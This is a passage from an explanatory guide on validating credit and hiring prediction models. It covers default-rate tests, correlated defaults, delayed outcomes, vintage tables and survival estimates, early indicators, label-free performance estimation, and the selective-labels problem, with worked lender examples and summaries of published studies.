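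S = (AUC at development − current AUC) / s,

where s is the standard deviation of the current AUC. For the lender, s is about 0.015. If the AUC at development was 0.62, S is about 2.1, and a drop that large would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. The test treats the figure from development as exact, although it also came from a sample. For portfolios with few defaults, the ECB lets banks combine three years of data.

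### The cost of errors at the approval threshold

Suppose the lender earns $600 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $7,400 on a default. If p is the risk of default, the average profit on a loan is

(1 − p) × $600 − p × $7,400 = $600 − $8,000p.

This is zero at p = 7.5%, so a lender interested only in profit would approve applicants below 7.5% and reject those above it. It also matches the costs used earlier, where approving an applicant with a 15% risk loses $600 on average and rejecting one with a 5% risk gives up $200.

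The month's 5,700 repaid loans earned $3.42 million and the 300 defaults cost $2.22 million, leaving a profit of $1.2 million. The 5% band should have earned $200,000 but earned only $40,000. Its actual default rate of 7% was still below the threshold, so approving these borrowers was profitable even though the model underestimated their risk. This calculation leaves out the $600 the lender gave up on each rejected applicant who would have repaid, because the lender can't observe those outcomes.

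A model can rank applicants as well as before and still badly misestimate their risk. Suppose interest rates rise and every borrower's risk becomes 1.6 times the prediction, so a borrower with a predicted risk of 5% has a true risk of 8%. The expected number of defaults rises from 300 to 480. The order of the bands stays the same, and the AUC is 0.60, slightly higher than before. But every loan with a predicted risk above about 4.7% now has a true risk above 7.5% and loses money on average. This group includes 4,000 of the 6,000 loans, and the lender loses $240,000 on the month instead of earning $1.2 million.

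This kind of failure is easy to repair. The lender can keep the model and either multiply its predictions by 1.6 or lower the threshold to 4.7%. Poor discrimination is harder to fix because it usually takes better data or a new model. The model could also fail in the opposite way. If it gave every borrower a 5% risk, it would predict the month's total perfectly but have an AUC of 0.5.

### Are 70 defaults too many?

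The lender now has to decide whether the 5% band is a problem or just bad luck. If its 1,000 loans default independently, the standard deviation of the number of defaults is

√(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 6.9.

The 70 defaults are 20 more than forecast, a difference of 2.9 standard deviations. In an exact binomial test, the chance of at least 70 defaults is about 0.35% if the true risk is 5%.

The ECB requires a closely related test, the Jeffreys test. It starts with a deliberately vague probability distribution for the true default rate and updates it with the data. If D of N customers default, the result is a beta distribution with parameters D + ½ and N − D + ½. The p-value is the probability that this distribution gives to default rates at or below the predicted PD. For 70 defaults in 1,000 loans and a predicted PD of 5%, the p-value is about 0.3%, so the true rate is very unlikely to be 5%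 or lower.

Banks run the test on each risk grade and on the whole portfolio. The lender would run six tests, and at the usual 5% level, up to about a quarter of months would produce at least one false alarm even if the model were perfect. The result for the 5% band is still significant after allowing for six tests, since six times 0.3% is under 2%. The test is one-sided and detects only PDs that are too low. This suits a supervisor worried about capital, but the lender should also test for PDs that are too high, because they lead it to reject good customers.

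The ECB's *Instructions for supervised entities on how to complete the form* (2024) require significant banks to report validation results for all approved internal models. American supervisors don't prescribe a test. When they issued new guidance in April 2026, the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

### Correlated defaults

Both tests assume that defaults are independent, which is rarely true of loans made in the same economy. If ρ is the correlation between any two borrowers' defaults, the standard deviation becomes

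√(n × p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]).

The term in square brackets is the design effect from the discussion of clustered reviews, with the whole band as one cluster. A correlation of 0.01 means that if one borrower defaults, the chance that another given borrower does so rises from 5% to about 5.95%. This effect is small for each pair, but 1,000 loans contain almost half a million pairs, so the standard deviation rises from 6.9 to about 23. The 20 extra defaults are now less than one standard deviation above the forecast, and a result at least this bad would happen in somewhat less than one cohort in five.

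The model could still be wrong. If the true risk were 7%, the lender should expect 70 defaults. When defaults are correlated, one cohort provides too little information to distinguish a bad model from a bad year.

If defaults are correlated, adding more loans from the same year barely reduces the uncertainty in the default rate. For all 6,000 loans, the standard deviation of the number of defaults is about 17 if they are independent and 132 if ρ is 0.01. With ρ at 0.01, the standard deviation of the default rate is 2.2 percentage points, and it would be almost the same for 60,000 loans. To learn how much default rates vary from year to year, the lender needs data from several years, ideally including a recession. A lender that has operated for only five good years will probably underestimate ρ.

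Comparing the bands with each other is more informative. A recession should raise defaults in every band, but in the example month the other four bands had slightly fewer defaults than expected. This suggests that the cause is specific to the 5% band, though it could still be a local shock. The lender should check whether the 70 defaulters have something in common, such as an employer or a loan product.

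### Retention, output and supervisor ratings

An employer can run the same calculations if its system predicts, for example, the chance that a new hire will stay six months, but most employers have far fewer cases. If a company hires 40 people with a predicted 80% chance of staying and 28 stay instead of 32, the gap is only 1.6 standard deviations. The employer must also decide what counts as a successful hire, which is less obvious than whether a borrower defaulted.

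Retention is the easiest measure to record, and it can be recorded for everyone who starts. It matters most where training is expensive and people leave quickly. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) covers 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. Among workers who had left, the median stay was 99 days, and new hires spent the first several weeks in paid training. But retention is an imperfect measure of performance, because some people leave when they are good enough to get a better job, and a mediocre worker may stay for years.

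Output is closer than retention to what an employer wants, if the work consists of similar tasks that each person does alone. Hoffman and colleagues had data on output per hour for 62,427 workers, about a quarter of hires. These workers had stayed longer than average, partly because nobody has measurable output before finishing training. Those among them who stayed longer produced more per hour, so the two measures were broadly consistent. They might diverge in sales, for example, where the best performers may get the most outside offers.

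Supervisor ratings can cover teamwork and judgment, which often can't be measured with counts. But ratings depend on who gives them, and a supervisor who wanted a different candidate may rate the new hire harshly. Like reviewers, supervisors who have seen the AI's score may stay close to it, so the employer should hide the scores from them.

The employer should choose its main measure before looking at the results. Otherwise, with three measures and several time periods, it could almost always find a combination that makes the AI look good.

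### Experiments on hiring

Two older studies tested whether following an algorithm leads to better hires. Hoffman and colleagues studied firms that introduced an online test rating applicants green, yellow or red, but still let managers hire whomever they liked. The data cover nearly 266,000 hires, about 91,000 of them made by 445 managers after the test was introduced. Introducing the test increased the average time hires stayed in the job by about 25%.

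A manager made an exception by hiring a yellow applicant while passing over a green one, or a red applicant while passing over a yellow or green one. On average, managers made 22% of possible exceptions. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time, even compared with managers at the same location who had similar applicants. Exceptions didn't noticeably improve output per hour, so managers don't seem to have traded retention for productivity.

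The study also assessed individual exceptions by comparing passed-over applicants who got a job at the same firm in a later month with the applicants hired ahead of them. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. Greens also stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that estimate was imprecise.

Nobody randomly assigned managers to follow or ignore the test, and the data don't include job offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would wrongly appear to have made an exception. The results held in groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where such errors are less likely. The study shows that managers who made many exceptions did worse, but some of their exceptions may have been good decisions.

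*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) avoided this weakness by randomising. A large company trained an algorithm to predict which applicants for a software engineering job at one location would pass its interviews. In randomly selected cases, the algorithm overrode the choices of experienced résumé screeners. Candidates chosen by the algorithm but not by a screener were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and get an offer than candidates chosen by both. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer, and those hired were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. The interviewers didn't know how a candidate had been selected, so they couldn't favour the algorithm's choices.

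Later randomised studies have tested generative AI. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with a recruitment company that received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines between March and June 2025. The company randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision.

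| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 13,557 | 40,103 |
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% |
| Still employed, as a share of those who started | 82% | 82% |

One-month retention across all applicants was 17% higher with the AI interviewer. But the last row, calculated from the study's counts, shows that people who started the job were about equally likely to stay in both groups. Retention across applicants rose because the AI interviews led to more hires, which is still useful to a company that needs staff. Only 15% of the company's recruiters had predicted more offers with AI interviews, and only 13% had predicted higher retention.

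The experiment tested AI as an interviewer, not as a judge of applicants. Recruiters knew who had conducted each interview, and gave higher scores to applicants interviewed by the AI than to those they had interviewed themselves, so some of the extra offers may reflect a difference in scoring. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* notes that the results come from one provider, one labour market and one type of job. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory position at the recruitment company. A revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), adds that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

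*Better Together* (2025) shows why an employer can't simply compare applicants who completed an AI interview with those who didn't. Only about a quarter of the people invited completed one, and those who did may have wanted the job more than the rest. One of its experiments therefore uses a fixed group of 1,108 people who had completed the interview and varies only whether the recruiter sees the AI's report.

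Another field experiment, *A Brave New World of Hiring*, followed applicants' later careers and found that an AI assessment predicted their employment success substantially better than human recruiters did. Later employment is a broader measure than performance in one job, so an employer should still check whether the scores predict who does well in its own jobs.

### Comparing the recommendation, the blind review and the outcome

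The lender can learn more by comparing the AI's recommendation, the blind reviewer's judgment and the outcome for each decision. Suppose reviewers judged all 10,000 of the month's decisions correctly. As before, 120 approvals and 290 rejections were wrong, and the wrongly approved borrowers had a 15% risk of default.

| AI | Blind reviewer | Outcome | Cases | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
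| Approve | Approve | Repaid | 5,598 | The system followed the policy and the loan made money |
| Approve | Approve | Defaulted | 282 | Normal losses, unless there are more than predicted |
| Approve | Reject | Repaid | 102 | A decision error that did no financial damage |
| Approve | Reject | Defaulted | 18 | A decision error followed by a loss |
| Reject | Reject | Unknown | 3,710 | The system followed the policy, but nobody knows who would have repaid |
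| Reject | Approve | Unknown | 290 | A wrongful rejection |

Individual cases prove little, so the lender should compare default rates. Of the approvals that reviewers would have rejected, 15% defaulted, compared with 4.8% of those they agreed with. The policy's rules therefore help identify risky borrowers. If both groups had defaulted at 4.8%, the lender would have reason to question the rules the system broke, although some rules exist to comply with the law or to protect borrowers from debts they can't afford.

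The 102 repaid loans were still decision errors, so their repayment doesn't show that the reviewers were wrong. For the 290 wrongful rejections, the review is the only evidence the lender has. Loan officers may override a few rejections, which lets the lender see whether those applicants repay, but officers choose them for a reason, and the other rejected applicants may be quite different.

When reviewers and the AI agree but outcomes are worse than predicted, the standard they share may be wrong. Suppose the policy counts overtime pay as regular income. The AI approves 400 borrowers who depend on overtime, each with a predicted default risk of 5%, and blind reviewers approve almost all of them too. The lender expects 20 defaults and gets 40. The gap is 4.6 standard deviations if defaults are independent, and still about 2 if the correlation between them (ρ) is 0.01.

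The lender should rule out two other explanations before it blames the policy. If most of the 40 worked for one employer that cut overtime, that cut may have caused the defaults. The AI and the reviewers may also have made the same mistake, such as reading a one-off bonus as overtime. The lender can check for this by asking employers to confirm the income. If neither explanation fits, the credit committee could decide to count only half of overtime pay. It should then test the new rule on later loans, because anyone who searches through enough defaults will find some group that did badly by chance.

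Retraining the model on recent repayments might correct its predictions for these borrowers, but it wouldn't change the policy. Reviewers would keep approving these borrowers and would record any rejections by the new model as errors.

The lender reviews only 500 decisions a month. A simple random sample of that size contains about 300 approvals. Reviewers would reject about six of them, and probably only one of those six borrowers would default. Two years of reviews would yield about 144 approvals that reviewers would have rejected, with around 22 defaults, compared with about seven if these borrowers were no riskier than the others.

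The same comparison works for written hiring criteria. Suppose a job requires three years' experience, the AI and the blind reviewers agree on who has it, and the people hired still perform badly. The requirement may then be a poor predictor of job performance. Cowgill found some evidence of this in software engineering, where the algorithm's advantage came from candidates screeners tended to pass over, including those without previous work experience, a referral or a degree from an elite college.

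## Outcomes that arrive late

The comparison with defaults assumed that every loan had been open for 12 months, but many of the loans that the lender's current model approved are newer than that.

### Choosing the maturity window

The maturity window is the time that must pass before the lender counts an outcome as known. With a 12-month window, a borrower who defaults in month 13 counts as a success. Suppose the loans run for three years and another 200 of the example month's 6,000 borrowers default after the first year. The default rate over the life of the loans is 8.3%, but only 300 of the 500 defaults fall within the 12-month window.

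A 36-month window would catch all of them, but the results would arrive three years after the decisions. If the lender replaces its model every 18 months, each new result would describe a model two versions old. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the usual delay at 12 to 36 months in consumer credit and 30 to 180 days in fraud detection, where disputes and investigations take time to settle. Advertisers have the same problem when they wait to see whether a click leads to a purchase. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (2026) describes the problem as a trade-off between fresh models and correct labels.

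The lender can report both a 12-month and a 36-month default rate. A model that predicts default within 12 months should be tested over 12 months, even if more borrowers default later. Older cohorts show what share of defaults the shorter window misses. The 12-month rate is a good guide to the final rate if about 60% of defaults came in the first year in every older cohort, but not if that share ranged from 40% to 80%.

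### Pending cases are not successes

Suppose 300 of 6,000 borrowers will eventually default, but only 30 do so by month three. An analyst who divides 30 by 6,000 at that point gets a default rate of 0.5% instead of 5%, because the other 270 still look like good borrowers.

The same mistake can make a growing lender seem to improve. A lender might have four cohorts of 6,000 loans, now three, six, nine and 12 months old, with 30, 120, 210 and 300 defaults. Together they show 660 defaults in 24,000 loans, or 2.75%. If the youngest cohort had twice as many loans and twice as many defaults, the combined rate would be 2.3%, even though borrowers would be no less likely to default.

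Leaving out the pending loans creates a bias in the other direction. If 120 borrowers have repaid in full by month three and 30 have defaulted, the default rate among finished loans is 20%.

Unfinished outcomes also bias models trained on them. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui and Fujita, 2020) calls the mismatch between training labels and final outcomes a feedback shift. *MTL-MHOL* (2026) points out that the mislabelling goes only one way, since a pending case can become an event but a recorded event doesn't disappear. A credit model trained on three-month-old loans would therefore underestimate risk.

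### Comparing cohorts at the same age

A vintage table lists cohorts in rows and their ages in columns. The example month is January, and the lender draws up the table at the end of the following January. Each cohort has 6,000 loans, and each entry is the cohort's total defaults by that age.

| Loans issued in | By month 3 | By month 6 | By month 9 | By month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 30 | 120 | 210 | 300 |
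| April | 28 | 118 | 207 | |
| July | 31 | 122 | | |
| October | 45 | | | |

Each column shows loans of the same age. October's 45 defaults stand out, and if defaults are independent, chance alone would produce that many well under 1% of the time. A recession would show up along a diagonal, because it affects every cohort in the same calendar month but at a different age.

The lender can also use the table to forecast. In the January cohort, a tenth of the year's defaults had occurred by month three, so the lender multiplies October's 45 defaults by ten and expects 450, a default rate of 7.5%. Even if the pattern holds, chance variation in the early count alone gives this forecast a range of about 5.3% to 9.7%.

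But the pattern may not hold. Suppose the collections team has started to identify hopeless cases sooner. The same 300 borrowers will default within the year, but 45 of them have already done so by month three. The final rate is still 5%, and the forecast of 7.5% is a false alarm. The expected early count is

early count = N × p × F,

where N is the number of loans, p the final default rate and F the share of those defaults that arrive by month three. Both 6,000 × 7.5% × 10% and 6,000 × 5% × 15% equal 45, so the lender can't tell from this count whether borrowers have become riskier or defaults are just arriving sooner. By month six it will know more. Riskier borrowers would have produced about 180 defaults by then, while a change in timing should leave the count much closer to 120.

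A delay in defaults is more dangerous than a speed-up. If the lender gives new borrowers a three-month payment holiday, none of them will default early, and the method will forecast a final default rate of zero.

### Kaplan–Meier estimates

The Kaplan–Meier method combines cohorts of different ages and uses each loan for as long as the lender has observed it. A loan that hasn't defaulted by the latest check is censored, which means the lender knows it has lasted, say, six months but not what will happen next. The estimated share of loans that survive to age t is

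S(t) = Π (1 − dⱼ/nⱼ),

where dⱼ is the number of defaults in period j and nⱼ the number of loans the lender observed through that period and that hadn't defaulted before it. The product runs over all periods up to t. For the four cohorts in the table:

| Months | Loans observed | Defaults | Share defaulting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 24,000 | 134 | 0.56% |
| 4–6 | 17,911 | 271 | 1.51% |
| 7–9 | 11,762 | 179 | 1.52% |
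| 10–12 | 5,790 | 90 | 1.55% |

Multiplying the four survival rates gives about 0.949, so the estimated 12-month default rate is 5.1%. Dividing the 674 defaults so far by 24,000 loans would give 2.8%. If defaults are independent, including the younger cohorts reduces the margin of error from 0.55 percentage points for the January cohort alone to about 0.42.

The method assumes that the October loans will behave as the older loans did at the same ages. The estimate for months 10 to 12 comes entirely from January's borrowers. If the lender introduced a new model in June, it should estimate a separate curve for each model, even though the new model's curve will stop after a few months.

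### Early repayment and resignation

A borrower who repays in full in month four can no longer default. Early repayment is therefore a competing event, one that rules out the event the lender is counting. Treating these loans as censored would wrongly assume they could still default later.

Early repayments can be common. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, counts 534,724 of them in 35.6 million monthly records of American mortgages, or about 1.5% a month. At that rate, about 520 of the lender's 6,000 borrowers would repay within six months. If another 120 default by then, and 180 of the remaining 5,360 default in the second half of the year, the share of all borrowers who default is 300 in 6,000, or 5%. A Kaplan–Meier calculation that censors the early repayers gives 1 − (1 − 120/6,000) × (1 − 180/5,360), or 5.3%, which is roughly what the default rate would have been if nobody had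 been able to repay early.

The correct figure is the cumulative incidence. For each period, the lender multiplies the share of all borrowers whose loans are still open by the share of those borrowers who default, then adds up the results. Here, the cumulative incidence is 2% + (5,360/6,000 × 180/5,360) = 5%.

Xu notes that when interest rates fall and borrowers refinance, early repayments can jump without any change in how the model's scores relate to repayment. Suppose 2,000 of the lender's borrowers repay within six months instead of 520, and the others default at the same rate as before. The 12-month default rate falls to 4.2%, but the model hasn't improved and the borrowers are no safer. Borrowers who refinance may also be safer than average, in which case the default rate among the remaining loans would rise. The lender should therefore report defaults among open loans as well as the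 cumulative incidence.

Employers have the same problem with resignations. Someone who resigns in month four can't be dismissed for poor performance in month eight, so a team that people leave quickly may have a low dismissal rate even if it hires badly.

### Models of the delay

A loan's age is itself evidence about its risk. If F(e) is the share of the year's defaults that arrive by age e, the chance that a loan still open at that age will default before month 12 is

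p(1 − F(e)) / (1 − pF(e)).

A borrower's initial risk of 5% falls to 4.5% after three months, 3.1% after six and 1.6% after nine. In *Delay Complexity Dimension*, Gaikwad (2026) makes the same point about online shoppers, who are less likely to buy at all if they haven't bought within a week.

Gaikwad traces the applied research on this problem to Olivier Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014). Chapelle fitted two models together, one for whether a click leads to a purchase and one for how long the purchase takes. A click that has led to a purchase provides data for both models. A click with no purchase so far may still lead to one or may never do so, and the calculation accounts for the probability of each. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) describes the purchase model as a logistic regression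 and the delay as following an exponential distribution. After training, Chapelle kept only the purchase model.

An exponential distribution makes events most frequent at the start, so it fits the lender poorly, because defaults are rare in the first three months. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) instead learns the shape of the delay from the data. Its model predicted purchases better than the exponential version on a real dataset. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for the Entire Space Conversion Rate Prediction* (2020) divides the delay into days, with a last category for anything longer, and lets the timing depend on the user and the product. A lender could divide the delay into months and let the timing depend on the loan type.

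Yasui and Fujita instead reweight the training cases with a method that needs no formula for the delay. The lender picks a date a year ago and notes which loans looked good then. It already knows which of those later defaulted, so it can train a model to predict how often a loan of a given age and type changes from good to bad. It then applies that model to today's pending loans. *MTL-MHOL* notes that such a correction helps only if the cutoff mislabels a meaningful number of cases. For this lender, a cutoff at month three mislabels 270 of the 300 defaulters, but one at month 11 mislabels only about 30.

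All of these methods learn the timing from past data, so a sudden change in how quickly defaults arrive can make their estimates wrong, as it can with simple scaling. They also mostly predict whether an event will happen, not how large it will be, which matters to a lender that keeps recovering money for months after a default.

### Missed first payments and 90-day retention

An early indicator is a result that arrives before the outcome and helps predict it. Suppose 240 of the 6,000 borrowers miss their first payment, and 90 of them (37.5%) default, compared with 210 of the other 5,760 (3.6%). If 360 borrowers in a new cohort of the same size miss their first payment, the lender would expect about 341 defaults, or 5.7%. The indicator is available after a month, and a count of 240 missed payments is less noisy than the 30 defaults known by month three.

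Now suppose the lender starts collecting first payments by direct debit. Forgetful borrowers no longer miss them, and the number of missed payments falls to 120. The forecast drops to 4.3%, but the borrowers who can't afford their loans still default, so the true rate stays at 5%. A missed first payment still predicts default for individual borrowers, but the lender can no longer use the old relationship to forecast a cohort's default rate.

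A surrogate is an early result that can stand in for the final outcome when comparing two policies or models. The standard condition, from the statistician Ross Prentice, is that once the early result is known, the final outcome no longer depends on which policy was used. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) splits this into two requirements: the policy must affect the final outcome only through the early result, and no hidden factor may influence both the early result and the final outcome. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) adds comparability, meaning that the early result and final outcome must be related in the new data as they were in the old, a requirement that direct debit breaks.

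If the conditions fail, an indicator can even make the worse model look better. A new lending model might favour applicants who have just received a large lump sum. They would make their first repayments easily and then default once the money ran out, so the new model would look better than the old one after a month and worse after a year.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from online platforms and universities agreed on at a workshop about this problem. Most thought that long-term effects rarely reverse short-term ones, but they named cases where reversals are more common, including changes to signals of content quality. Facebook once switched off some quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they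 were less active.

The participants found that the best early indicator is often the short-term version of the outcome, which for the lender would be defaults by month three. They made an exception for rare, one-off events such as travel bookings, where other signals may work better. Defaults are also rare, one-off events, so missed payments are worth testing as an early indicator.

Early decisions can agree well with later ones overall and still miss many improvements. Sigerson and colleagues cite *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), an analysis of Netflix experiments in which decisions after two weeks would have matched decisions after two months 95% of the time. Of the changes that an index of early results would have launched, 79% would also have been launched at two months, but the index found only 65% of the changes that would have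 been launched at two months. Overall agreement can be high despite these misses if most experiments lead to no launch. Lenders also have to wait much longer than two months for outcomes.

The lender can test an indicator on matured cohorts. For each cohort, it forecasts the final default rate using only what it knew by the third month, then compares the forecast with the actual rate. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a similar test with customer revenue over 18 months. Choosing which customers to target based on their first one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat the existing policy, even though early revenue is part of the 18-month total.

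The forecasts should also beat a simple guess. If they miss the final rate by 0.4 percentage points on average, and predicting 5% every time misses by 0.5, the indicator adds little. Cohorts from before and after a change of model or payment method are the most useful because they show whether the relationship between the indicator and the final rate holds after such changes. A lender with only two or three of these cohorts can't rule out that it fails. Sigerson and colleagues likewise warn that most validations are too weak to detect broken assumptions because there are too few long experiments.

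An employer can test 90-day retention in the same way. This measure may mislead if the employer pays a bonus on day 90, since people may stay for the bonus and leave the next week. A supervisor's rating after three months is another option, though ratings can misrepresent performance even when they arrive on time.

### Estimating accuracy from the model's own scores

Some methods need no outcomes from the new cases. The simplest, average confidence, averages the probabilities the model gives to its own answers. If the model approves 6,000 borrowers with an average predicted risk of 5%, the method estimates that 95% of them will repay.

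Confidence-based performance estimation, or CBPE, extends this to other measures. It adds up the predicted probabilities separately for approvals and rejections, which gives an expected number of each kind of right and wrong answer. Its numbers for rejected applicants, whose outcomes the lender will never see, are just the model's own predictions.

CBPE works if the model is well calibrated, which is what the lender wants to check. In the 5% band from the example month, it would have estimated 50 defaults, but there were 70. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) makes the same objection and notes that CBPE typically overestimates performance when the relationship between features and outcomes changes.

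These methods are more useful when the mix of applicants changes. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, propose a version that adapts to the new mix. They train a second model to tell old cases from new ones and use it to give more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. If applicants under 25 made up 10% of the matured loans and make up 30% of the new ones, each of their matured loans gets a weight of 3, and every other matured loan gets a weight of 0.78. The method then recalibrates the scores on the reweighted loans, whose outcomes are known, and applies CBPE to the new loans.

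They tested it on 959 combinations of models and US census datasets and found it more accurate than the alternatives. Three of the four authors work at NannyML, which sells monitoring software. In *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) found that plain average confidence beat more complex methods in many simulated cases, but that the best choice depended heavily on the case.

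Białek and colleagues assume that the only change is covariate shift, so an applicant with given features is as risky as before. Without some such assumption the problem has no solution, because the same application forms are compatible with very different default rates. Suppose 20% of past applicants had high debts and a 15% risk of default, while the other 80% had a 2.5% risk, for an overall rate of 5%. Now 30% of applicants have high debts. If the risk in each group is unchanged, the default rate rises to 6.25%. But the cause could instead be label shift, where the default rate changes but defaulters and repayers each have the same profile as before. In the old data, 60% of defaulters and about 18% of repayers had high debts, so 30% of applicants would have high debts only if the default rate were almost 29%. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022)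 gives the general argument that any method that is right under one kind of shift must be wrong under the other.

Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, tested several of these methods on models that detect disease in chest X-rays. The accuracy estimates were off by about 0.7 percentage points on average for images from the dataset used to train each model, and by about five for images from other datasets. CBPE was also very poor at estimating how often a positive finding was correct. When the researchers varied the share of patients with fluid around the lungs from 5% to 95%, every method performed poorly. A recession would cause a similar change for the lender by making defaults more common.

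Models can also stay confident on unfamiliar cases. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) tested image models on new varieties of objects they had learned to recognise. Accuracy fell by 29 to 40 percentage points on three datasets and by 7 to 13 on a fourth, while average confidence fell by only 2 to 16.

Monitoring the inputs has the same blind spot. Solozobov altered records of 1.37 million loans from the online lender Lending Club and ran four monitors that used only features and scores. When he changed the outcomes but not the features, as in pure concept drift, the monitors' readings stayed the same, as they must. In a simulation in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), the share of a classifier's positive predictions that were correct fell from 78% to below 70%, and no monitor of this kind gave a reliable signal. A check based on real outcomes detected the decline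 soon after it began if the outcomes were available immediately, but never detected it if they took a year to arrive.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) instead uses disagreement between models, with the aim of raising an alarm only for changes that reduce accuracy. This may reduce false alarms, but models trained on the same old loans will miss a change in risk that doesn't appear in the application forms. Before relying on any of these methods, the lender should test them on matured cohorts, including at least one from a year in which defaults rose unexpectedly.

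## Outcomes missing for rejected applicants

The lender will never have outcomes for the 4,000 applicants it rejected, however long it waits. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the same gap in bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant.

If the lender had approved everyone, the 300 known defaults would still have happened. The overall default rate would have been 3% if none of the other 4,000 applicants had defaulted, and 43% if all of them had. Repayment records alone can't narrow this range. A lender with ten times as many applications would face the same range, because the uncertainty comes from missing outcomes, not from chance.

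### Why results for borrowers don't carry over

The lender can report that 95% of its approved applicants repaid, but that figure alone doesn't show how well the system separates applicants who would repay from those who would default. That also depends on how many of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, as three possible rates illustrate.

| Default rate if approved | Rejected applicants who would have defaulted | Rejected applicants who would have repaid | Share of all would-be defaulters the system rejected |
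|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 320 | 3,680 | 52% |
| 20% | 800 | 3,200 | 73% |
| 40% | 1,600 | 2,400 | 84% |

All three rows fit the same repayment records. In the first row, the rejections were barely worthwhile, because the lender breaks even at a default risk of 7.5% and saved only about $40 per rejected applicant. In the last row, it saved $2,600 per rejected applicant. The rest of the example assumes the middle row, in which 20% of the rejected applicants would have defaulted. Most would have repaid, but rejecting them as a group was still profitable.

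Testing a model only on borrowers can make its ranking of applicants look worse or better than it is. The narrow range of risk among borrowers keeps the lender's AUC low, but a model trained only on borrowers may do worse on kinds of applicant it has never seen, which a test on borrowers would miss. In *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) based a test on 7,414 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which had funded 44.9% of them. They simulated funding decisions and defaults for every applicant, so they could compare results for funded applicants with results for all. Looking only at funded applicants overstated the AUC of models trained only on funded loans and understated the gap in predicted risk between applicants from disadvantaged regions and others. The simulated defaults came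 from a model fitted to real funded loans, so the test couldn't show how unrecorded differences between funded and unfunded applicants would affect the results.

### Verification bias in medicine

Doctors have the same problem when they evaluate a screening test. They need a definitive examination, such as a biopsy, to be sure who has the disease, and they mostly order biopsies for people whose screening test was positive. The resulting error in the test's measured accuracy is called verification bias.

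In a hypothetical hospital, 1,000 patients take a screening test and 200 test positive. Doctors biopsy all 200 and find the disease in 120. They biopsy only 80 of the 800 patients who tested negative and find it in four. Among biopsied patients, the test detected 120 of 124 cases, or 97%. But 5% of the biopsied negatives had the disease, so about 40 of all 800 negatives probably had it, and the test probably detected about 120 of 160 cases, or 75%.

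Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published this correction in 1983. If T+ and T− are the test results and D is the disease, it is

P(T+ | D) = P(D | T+)P(T+) / [P(D | T+)P(T+) + P(D | T−)P(T−)].

The disease rates come from biopsied patients, and the shares of positive and negative results come from everyone. The correction also raises the share of healthy patients who test negative, from 49% to 90% in this example. It assumes that among patients with the same test result, those who are ill and those who are healthy are equally likely to be biopsied. If doctors biopsied negatives because of worrying symptoms, they would find a higher rate of disease than exists in the other 720, and the corrected figure of 75% would be too low. A hospital can reduce this problem by doing the calculation separately for patients with and without recorded symptoms.

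The correction works because the hospital followed up at least some of the negatives. The lender followed up none of its rejected applicants, so it has no estimate to replace the 5%.

Some medical datasets fill in missing outcomes by counting every untested patient as healthy. Chang and Wiens (2024) explain in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* how this can entrench bias. Doctors test women too rarely for heart disease, so a model trained on such records may recommend testing women less often. A lender that counted every rejected applicant as a defaulter would similarly train its next model to repeat its past rejections.

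### When recorded features explain the decision

The lender could estimate the missing outcomes from similar applicants it approved. This requires two assumptions. Among applicants with the same recorded features, those it approved must be as likely to default as those it rejected would have been. Every kind of applicant must also have had some chance of approval.

Before the lender had an AI system, its loan officers might have approved 500 of 2,000 applicants with high debts, and 75 of those 500 (15%) might have defaulted. Weighting counts each of the 500 borrowers four times, because each had a one in four chance of approval, and estimates 300 defaults among the 2,000. Modelling predicts a 15% risk for all 2,000, which gives the same estimate here. With many features the two estimates can differ, because weighting requires a model of who got approved and modelling requires a model of who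 defaults. Coston and colleagues used modelling to replace each missing outcome with a predicted risk.

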